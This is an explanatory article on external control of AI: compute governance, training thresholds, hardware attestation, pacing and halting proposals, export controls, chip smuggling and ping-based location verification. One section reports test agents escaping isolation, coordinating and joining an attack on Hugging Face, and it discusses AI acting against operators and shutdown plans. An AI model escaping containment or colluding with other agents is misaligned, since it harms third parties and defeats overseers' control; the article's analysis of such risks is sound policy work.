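# External technical control of AI systems and its international coordination

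## What external control of AI means and where it can be applied

External control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means directing, limiting or stopping it from outside the organisation that built or runs it. Governments are the most prominent outside controllers, but cloud companies also exercise external control when they refuse to rent computers to a customer, as do websites when they block automated visitors. The means of control are largely physical and commercial. Suppliers can withhold the specialised chips that AI systems need, the buildings that house those chips, electricity, or the accounts and software connections through which people use the systems.

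Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and filter their output. These internal measures depend on the developer's skill and goodwill, which outsiders may have no way to judge. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that the methods for understanding how an advanced model works internally are too weak to verify anything about it reliably to another party. Even if a government cannot confirm that a foreign model is safe, it may still be able to confirm how many chips the developer has.

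Outsiders may want to observe AI systems, limit them or stop them, and a tool that serves one of these purposes often fails at the others. Satellite photographs let outsiders observe a data centre but not limit or stop it. An export ban limits how many chips a country receives but does not show the exporting government what the chips already there are computing. Cutting the power to a building stops every computer in it, including those that have nothing to do with AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the slightly different categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility corresponds to observing. Allocation includes limiting but also covers giving computers to projects that a government favours, and enforcement includes both limiting and stopping.

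Training builds an AI model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs fit the training data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both use compute, or processing power. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips) to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Inference still uses a lot of energy in total because millions of people use the same model. Google estimated that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy in 2019–2021. But inference can be spread across many places, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips working together, so most proposals for external control concentrate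 on training.

### From chip machinery to the user

AI systems reach their users through a long industrial supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few suppliers control each stage. The shares below are Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026, although the one for Taiwan's factories comes from 2021 research.

| Link | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
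| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | the whole market |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
| Cloud computing | The three largest companies | 63% |
| Use of leading models | The largest single provider | 19% |

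In practice, the governments with authority over these firms control the upper links. The United States has used this control most, by limiting exports of advanced chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates export controls as the hardware measure that states have put into practice most fully. China also has leverage, because it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that the danger to buyers is being unable to get such an input at all, since its price is a negligible part of a chip's cost and hardly matters.

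Finished chips go into data centres, where the owner decides who may use them and the electricity company decides whether they run. Public authorities have a say through building permits and grid connections. In the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, so electricity already limits where large AI sites can be built. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which can see who their customers are and how much they use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these companies could secure the models they host, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules by cutting customers off.

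The next link is the developer, who can keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can then refuse a customer or withdraw the model. It gives up that power by publishing the weights, since anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Regulators also act at this link. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

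The model link is spread across many companies but concentrated in a few countries. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each participant's percentage share, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Developers of leading models score around 500 when counted as firms. Grouped by nationality, they scored 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released up to July. Almost all of the concentration is in the United States and China. Chinese open-weight models also drew about 66% of the traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. This is only one platform, but it suggests that much AI use is now beyond the reach of any rule that binds only American developers.

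Finally, control can be applied at the level of agents and users. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as browsing websites, writing code or making payments. Whoever runs the agent can halt it, as can the companies whose computers, accounts and tools it relies on. Control at this level is spread across a vast number of businesses and individuals, few of whom can see the whole task.

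### Why most proposals act on compute

The case for controlling AI through compute starts with compute's importance. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, and that the systems became more capable as it grew. Data and algorithms also matter, but they are information, which is hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and countable, and because a very concentrated industry produces it.

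Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size and the heat they give off. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Satellites can detect most buildings of that scale, and officials can identify them from planning applications. However, some may be underground or inside other industrial plants, and satellite images do not show which models the computers are running or whether they are doing AI work at all.

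The holder of a chip can exclude others from using it, for example by unplugging its network cable. Capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to anyone else, whereas a thousand people can hold the same algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Because supply is concentrated, a government can deal with a handful of firms instead of thousands. Rules can also be narrow enough to leave out phones, cars and games consoles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

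### Counting a training run

Because compute is countable, a law can attach duties to a number. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of the peak. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, 10,000 such chips would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

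That is three times the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Act then classes the model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The cluster in the example would cross the threshold after 29 days. It would draw about 13 megawatts by the power figures above, so the run that triggers these duties is also large enough to leave physical traces.

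The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines for model providers and adds a second method based on the model. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as for the 10,000 chips. An inspector who has both sets of figures can check one against the other. Providers may use either method, or another, if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

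Deciding what to include in the total is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission counts the compute a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it later discards. It excludes failed experiments and, in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs, the training of the "parent" model. A distilled model can therefore get much of its ability from a training run that is not counted in its own total.

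An outsider may be able to count the chips, but information about how hard and how long they worked comes from the operator's records. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to make such information checkable. These are functions in a chip, or in attached equipment such as a network card, that report on the chip's use or enforce a rule on it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would measure workloads, show how many chips are wired together, give evidence of a chip's location, or let a chip work only under a licence. Some may need new hardware, and others only new low-level software.

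Many of these designs rely on remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it runs. Usually, the manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into the chip. When a checker requests it, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key, and the checker tests the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid answer shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not what the program's user intends. If somebody extracts the key, the answer no longer proves even that. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware mechanisms could satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

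### What weakens control through compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If 10,000 chips working for 90 days can produce a dangerous ability today, then a year later about 3,300 chips could do it in the same time at the slow rate, and fewer than 170 at the fast one. A regulator might keep up with the slow rate by revising the threshold periodically, but at the fast rate the work would soon fit into clusters too small for anyone to notice.

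The European threshold is already becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

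Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Or they may get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Barnett thinks the second problem may partly limit itself, because heavy use of this kind could need a large cluster that inspectors already watch. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialised model, such as one built for a military purpose, may be dangerous after very little training compute, and they would leave such cases to other kinds of regulation. They also expect tight controls to push the targeted countries towards smuggling and building their own chip industries, which would reduce the concentration of chip supply that makes the controls work.

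The most serious weakness is that models can be copied. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, chip controls have to reach every small cluster that could run it, and a state that deletes its copies may be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, since containing them later may prove prohibitively difficult. The case that prevention is easier is strong, but regulators would need to know in advance which training runs to forbid. Compute is only a rough guide to this. Sastry and colleagues note that it predicts a model's average performance on its training task fairly well, but that particular abilities can appear without warning.

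## Choosing what the controls should achieve

A government that can count chips and estimate the size of training runs still has to decide what to use that ability for. Governments, AI companies and campaigners have proposed six main aims: denying powerful AI to rivals and criminals, attaching safety conditions to large training runs, pacing development, halting it, responding to emergencies, and deterring a rival's project by threatening to sabotage it. Many people in the debate support more than one aim, but the aims require different information and powers, so a control that works well for one can be useless for another.

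### What each aim requires

Export controls serve the aim of denial. To deny AI to a rival state, a government has to observe where chips go and who rents them, then limit sales of chips and chipmaking machines and keep the weights of its own companies' models from leaking. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent supporter of denial, asked the US government in September 2026 to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. He also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. Few criminals will try to buy large numbers of chips, so denying them AI mostly means securing model weights and vetting customers.

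Safety conditions allow development to continue as long as developers meet certain requirements. A regulator has to observe the size of training runs, test results and the developer's conduct, and be able to withhold permission from a developer that does not meet the requirements. The European Union's AI Act already imposes such requirements above its compute threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of the most advanced models publish test results and regular risk reports, and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that such a framework does not address catastrophic risks, because governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment.

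Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development or tying each step to conditions, short of a full halt. Outsiders would have to observe how fast companies' models are improving, including unreleased ones, and chip counts reveal little about that. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme that predates the current debate, would have AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that leading laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

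A halt goes further and stops training above some limit everywhere, so outsiders would have to find secret sites as well as watch known ones. Its best-known supporters signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the letter. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

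*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most literal design for a halt, a Compute Pause Button. This is a system of rules and devices that would prevent training above a compute threshold. Some chips would stop working after a fixed number of operations, or would need a licence to continue. Registers would track chips, their components and their buyers, and laws would limit exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the system would probably collapse if any one of these parts were missing. They compare it to taxation, in which legislators define taxable income, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards.

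Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals: 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for the speed of a cluster. A rule that covered only clusters above the speed limit would miss many of the training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A cluster at the speed limit, running at 40% of its peak, would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, which has a tenth of that peak speed, would reach it in 29 days at the same utilization. To keep up with better algorithms, Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

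In an emergency, the aim is to find the computers running a particular AI system and stop them quickly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give the examples of a system acting on its own against its operators' wishes and one that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. They consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the system runs only in data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could stop it if it has spread to personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. To slow the spread beforehand, they suggest having cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check that their customers are real people. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, proposes giving public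 authorities emergency powers to order a shutdown through the infrastructure a system depends on.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from developing destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that could produce it. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that relied on MAIM would have to observe a rival's progress, largely by spying, and be able to stop the project by damaging it. It would not need a treaty or inspectors. But the threat is weak if the rival can hide its project or spread it over many sites, and a government that misread its intelligence might attack a harmless data centre.

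### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to work out which tools a coordinated halt would need. They distinguish three capacities that a government might want. Restricting training means limiting the runs that produce new models, for example with a compute threshold. Restricting inference means limiting what people do with finished models, whether to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from doing AI research without oversight. Restricting post-training means limiting the further, usually much cheaper training that a developer gives a model after the main run, for example to make it better at programming.

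A threshold on training does not prevent the misuse of a model that already exists. Suppose that governments ban new training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but a criminal group already has a copy of a model with 300 billion weights. The group can use the model without training anything, so it stays within the limit. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a billion tokens of attack plans and malicious code would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.006% of the threshold. Inspectors looking for large training runs would not detect this. To stop the group, the authorities would have to find its copy of the weights or the computers running the model. Barnett and colleagues therefore say that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference.

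The paper grades the technological readiness of 35 interventions. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that implementing the intervention would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. Fifteen interventions get a high grade, twelve a medium and eight a low. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments "preliminary best estimates" and do not present tests or a survey of experts to support them. The grades also do not account for political feasibility. Verifiably closing a chip factory gets a high grade because satellite images and electricity records could confirm the closure, even if governments are unwilling to agree to it.

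The table below matches some of these interventions to the six aims. The grades are Barnett and colleagues' own 2025 estimates for individual interventions, not for the aims.

| Aim | Mechanisms it would need | Readiness, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Denying capability | Tracking chip shipments; controlling chipmaking equipment; securing model weights | High; medium; medium |
| Safety conditions | Compute thresholds; outside evaluation of models; auditors inside companies | High; high; medium |
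| Pacing | Capability thresholds; auditors inside companies; automated auditors | Medium; medium; low |
| Halting | Data centre inspections; verifiable closure of chip factories; limits enforced by the chips | High; high; low |
| Emergency response | Controls at data centres; chips that report their location; tracing a system that has spread | High; low; not graded |
| Deterrence | Espionage; sabotage | High; not graded |

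Barnett and colleagues then compare five plans, two of which are their own. Last-minute Wake-up is a plan for a world in which governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor AI compute worldwide and either switch chips off completely or allow only work that inspectors have verified. They would also ban some research into better algorithms and restrict the release of the most capable models. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, but say this may be impossible if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous work by then needs very little compute.

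Their other plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, would stop factories from making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories matter, and they are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could easily check that production had stopped without inspecting what existing chips were computing. As a last resort, one state might impose the moratorium alone, though Barnett and colleagues do not explain how. The plan depends on acting early because a moratorium would not affect chips already shipped, and the forecasts they cited in 2025 had the world's AI compute growing tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

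The third plan, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2024), aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades through national laws followed by a treaty. Developers would need licences above certain compute thresholds and would have to justify the safety of their systems, and AI that improves itself would be illegal. The fourth plan, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), relies more on the chips themselves to limit the compute used for any AI system. It would also increase the legal liability of developers whose systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. The fifth plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, pairs the threat of sabotage with export controls and tighter security to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

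All five plans need substantial control over compute, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also need to secure model weights and limit open releases, and most rely on at least some technology with a low readiness grade. This agreement across quite different plans is the paper's most useful result. It doesn't depend much on the exact grades, but it does depend on how Barnett and colleagues interpret the three plans by other authors, who, they acknowledge, do not necessarily endorse that interpretation. A government that has not yet settled on an aim therefore has a reason to start tracking chips now. Barnett and colleagues say that international tracking will become harder the longer governments wait.

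### The 2026 calls to pace development

Until 2026, the leading AI companies had mostly left talk of slowing down to their critics. On 28 July, employees of several of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that nobody could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

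According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind). Counts of the signatures vary with the date. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom had withheld their names. Willison gives 1,324, while Perez gives 1,293. OpenAI backed the statement as a company, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

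Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and, by Perez's account, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

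Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is for each leading company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

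In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Perez summarises this part of the plan as "coordinated capability checkpoints". Barnett and colleagues describe a similar device, the capability threshold, which pairs a measurable level of ability, such as a model being able to copy itself without help, with a response when a model reaches it. The response might be better security or a stop to further development. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spend the time on safety research. He rejected the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers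 to learn much about such risks from them.

Other leaders agreed within hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Their endorsements were short. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also made a specific commitment, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. None of these messages named a limit, which is much harder to agree on than the need to slow down.

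By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

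People who are more worried about AI find this too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei assumes that careful companies can make the risks very small. If they can't, slower development by the same methods would only postpone the disaster. Supporters of a halt therefore want development to stop until researchers know how to do it safely.

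### Arguments against pacing and halting

Slower development delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, even a one-year delay would mean many preventable deaths. Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions would slow some benefits, but argue that many benefits of narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, would remain available. That answer is less convincing if the medical advances depend on the general-purpose models that a halt would forbid. The harm from delay also varies greatly between proposals, since Amodei's extra year or two is much shorter than the two decades in *A Narrow Path*.

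Restraint also gives an advantage to anyone who abandons it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the companies might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. States face the same problem. Amodei wants export controls partly because they would preserve an American lead that leaves room for caution. However, China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, and denying a country chips makes it harder to obtain that country's cooperation.

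Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei assumes. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model does not automatically produce military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If that is right, a country would lose less by slowing down first. The argument is weaker if AI progress speeds up further AI progress, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

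Some critics distrust the companies that would help to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for restraint. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies would probably need an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei's essay gives them some support, because he says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. A limit that public authorities set and enforce would meet much of this objection.

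It would also give those authorities more power. A lasting halt would have to reach beyond data centres, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute that dangerous work requires. Barnett and colleagues therefore list tracking the location and employment of key researchers and monitoring their computers as possible measures. They acknowledge that such controls would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI development, but argue that governments would need much more invasive measures if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. However, a government could keep the surveillance long after the reason for it had gone, or use it against people who have nothing to do with AI. A moratorium on chip production would intrude less on individuals, since inspectors would watch factories.

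These drawbacks are easier to justify if the danger is large, but nobody can measure the danger well. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a pause, concede that AI lacks a long accident record like aviation's from which to calculate risks. The Improve the News Foundation summarises a sceptical view that existing systems have already disproved the premises of the case for a pause, and that a pause would do harm because people learn to defend against misuse through practical experience with AI.

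The Hugging Face attack counts against the first of those claims, because agents cooperated to attack a target that nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence about the scale of a future disaster. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so his warning depends on a forecast that similar agents will soon be far more capable. He estimated that a group of such agents would become able to take over the internet between March and September 2027.

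## Controlling who receives AI chips and checking where they are

All five plans that Barnett and colleagues compared depend on some control over compute. Governments control finished chips mostly through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The restrictions apply to products based on their technical performance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the relevant export classes as 3A090 and 4A090, which cover powerful chips and the computers that contain them.

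### How the controls reach goods made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and companies in other countries build them into servers, so a ban on shipments from American ports would not cover them. Under the US foreign direct product rule, therefore, goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machinery can also need an American licence. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machinery, so a Taiwanese manufacturer can break US law by filling an order from a Chinese customer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, describes the controls as covering advanced chips "produced with U.S. inputs and technology".

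Controls on chipmaking equipment limit a country's ability to make AI chips for itself. The United States cannot run these controls alone, because essential tools come from the Dutch company ASML and from Japanese firms. It had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, which they did in 2023.

Export rules also change. The US government decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the decision helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. They add that it does not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own AI industry, although changing that drive was the long-term reason for allowing the sales. Because some sales are now legal, investigators can no longer treat every advanced American chip in China as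 contraband. They have to know which model it is and who was allowed to buy it.

### What is known about smuggling

The foreign direct product rule gives BIS legal authority over a sale in Malaysia, but it does not provide inspectors to check the chips there. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that chip designers often do not sell directly to the people who use their chips. A chip may go from a server manufacturer to a distributor, then to a reseller and then to the user, and someone could divert it at each sale. Most of these sales happen abroad, which makes them hard for American police to detect and even harder to stop.

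Kondi used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company filings to trace several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Some routes go through universities, and others through intermediaries in Southeast Asia who forward the chips. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US authorities were already examining. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report that a market vendor arranged a shipment to Shenzhen worth more than $100 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

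Estimates of the total start from cases like these. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at the think tank CNAS then built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, as much compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. For 2024 alone, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill that would require location checks, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the same bill, mentions $2.5 billion from smuggled sales.

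These totals are very uncertain because they depend on the share of smuggling that investigators miss. Feldgoise says it matters a lot whether that share is 50% or 90%. Suppose the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. The true total would be 100,000 if investigators missed half of all smuggling, and 500,000 if they missed 90%. Better statistics cannot settle which figure is right without an independent way of finding chips. All the estimates still imply a trade large enough to matter. Even the lower total in the example would be enough to train a leading model if the buyers brought the chips together.

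BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and visits to foreign customers. These methods produce indictments, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can expose a particular smuggling ring, but it can't locate the chips after someone has unpacked and resold them.

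### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Location verification means obtaining technical evidence of where a chip is. Satellite positioning, which phones use, could locate chips far more precisely than regulators need, but someone holding a smuggled chip wants to falsify its location. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal. The report compares three families of methods.

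| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip works out its own position, for example by GPS | 3–100 m | Easy to fake; satellite signals may not reach indoors |
| The chip reports nearby phone masts or wireless networks | 50–500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public infrastructure; usually needs an added antenna |
| Servers time the chip's replies | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise; needs many secure servers in well-chosen places |

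IAPS prefers the third method despite its poor precision, because it is much harder to cheat. Network researchers have located computers by timing since at least 2004. Most people in the debate call the chip version ping-based location verification, after the short "ping" messages engineers use to test a connection.

Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key, of the kind used in remote attestation, and the checker has the matching public key, which can verify the chip's signature. The checker also controls servers, called landmarks, whose positions it knows. To test a chip, a landmark sends it a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply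 in advance.

The delay then gives a limit on the distance. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space but only about 200 km per millisecond in the glass of an optical fibre, and no message in the fibre can go faster. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km from the landmark. Indirect cable routes, queues in network equipment, and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all delay the reply, so the true distance is nearly always well below this limit.

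The chip's owner can easily use software to delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than the fibre allows. Suppose a company claims to keep its chips in Singapore but has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore could answer in a few milliseconds, which the company cannot imitate from Shenzhen. Adding delay would only enlarge the circle in which the chip might be and make the company's claim look weaker. The checker can treat the absence of a fast reply as a reason to investigate, even without working out where the chip has gone.

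Using several landmarks narrows the area, because each one produces a circle and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. If two landmarks 600 km apart both measure 4 milliseconds, each circle has a radius of 400 km and covers roughly 500,000 square kilometres. They overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 530 km long, covering about 73,000 square kilometres, or a seventh of either circle. A third landmark to one side could reduce the area further. Adding landmarks helps most when they surround the chip and at least one is close to it.

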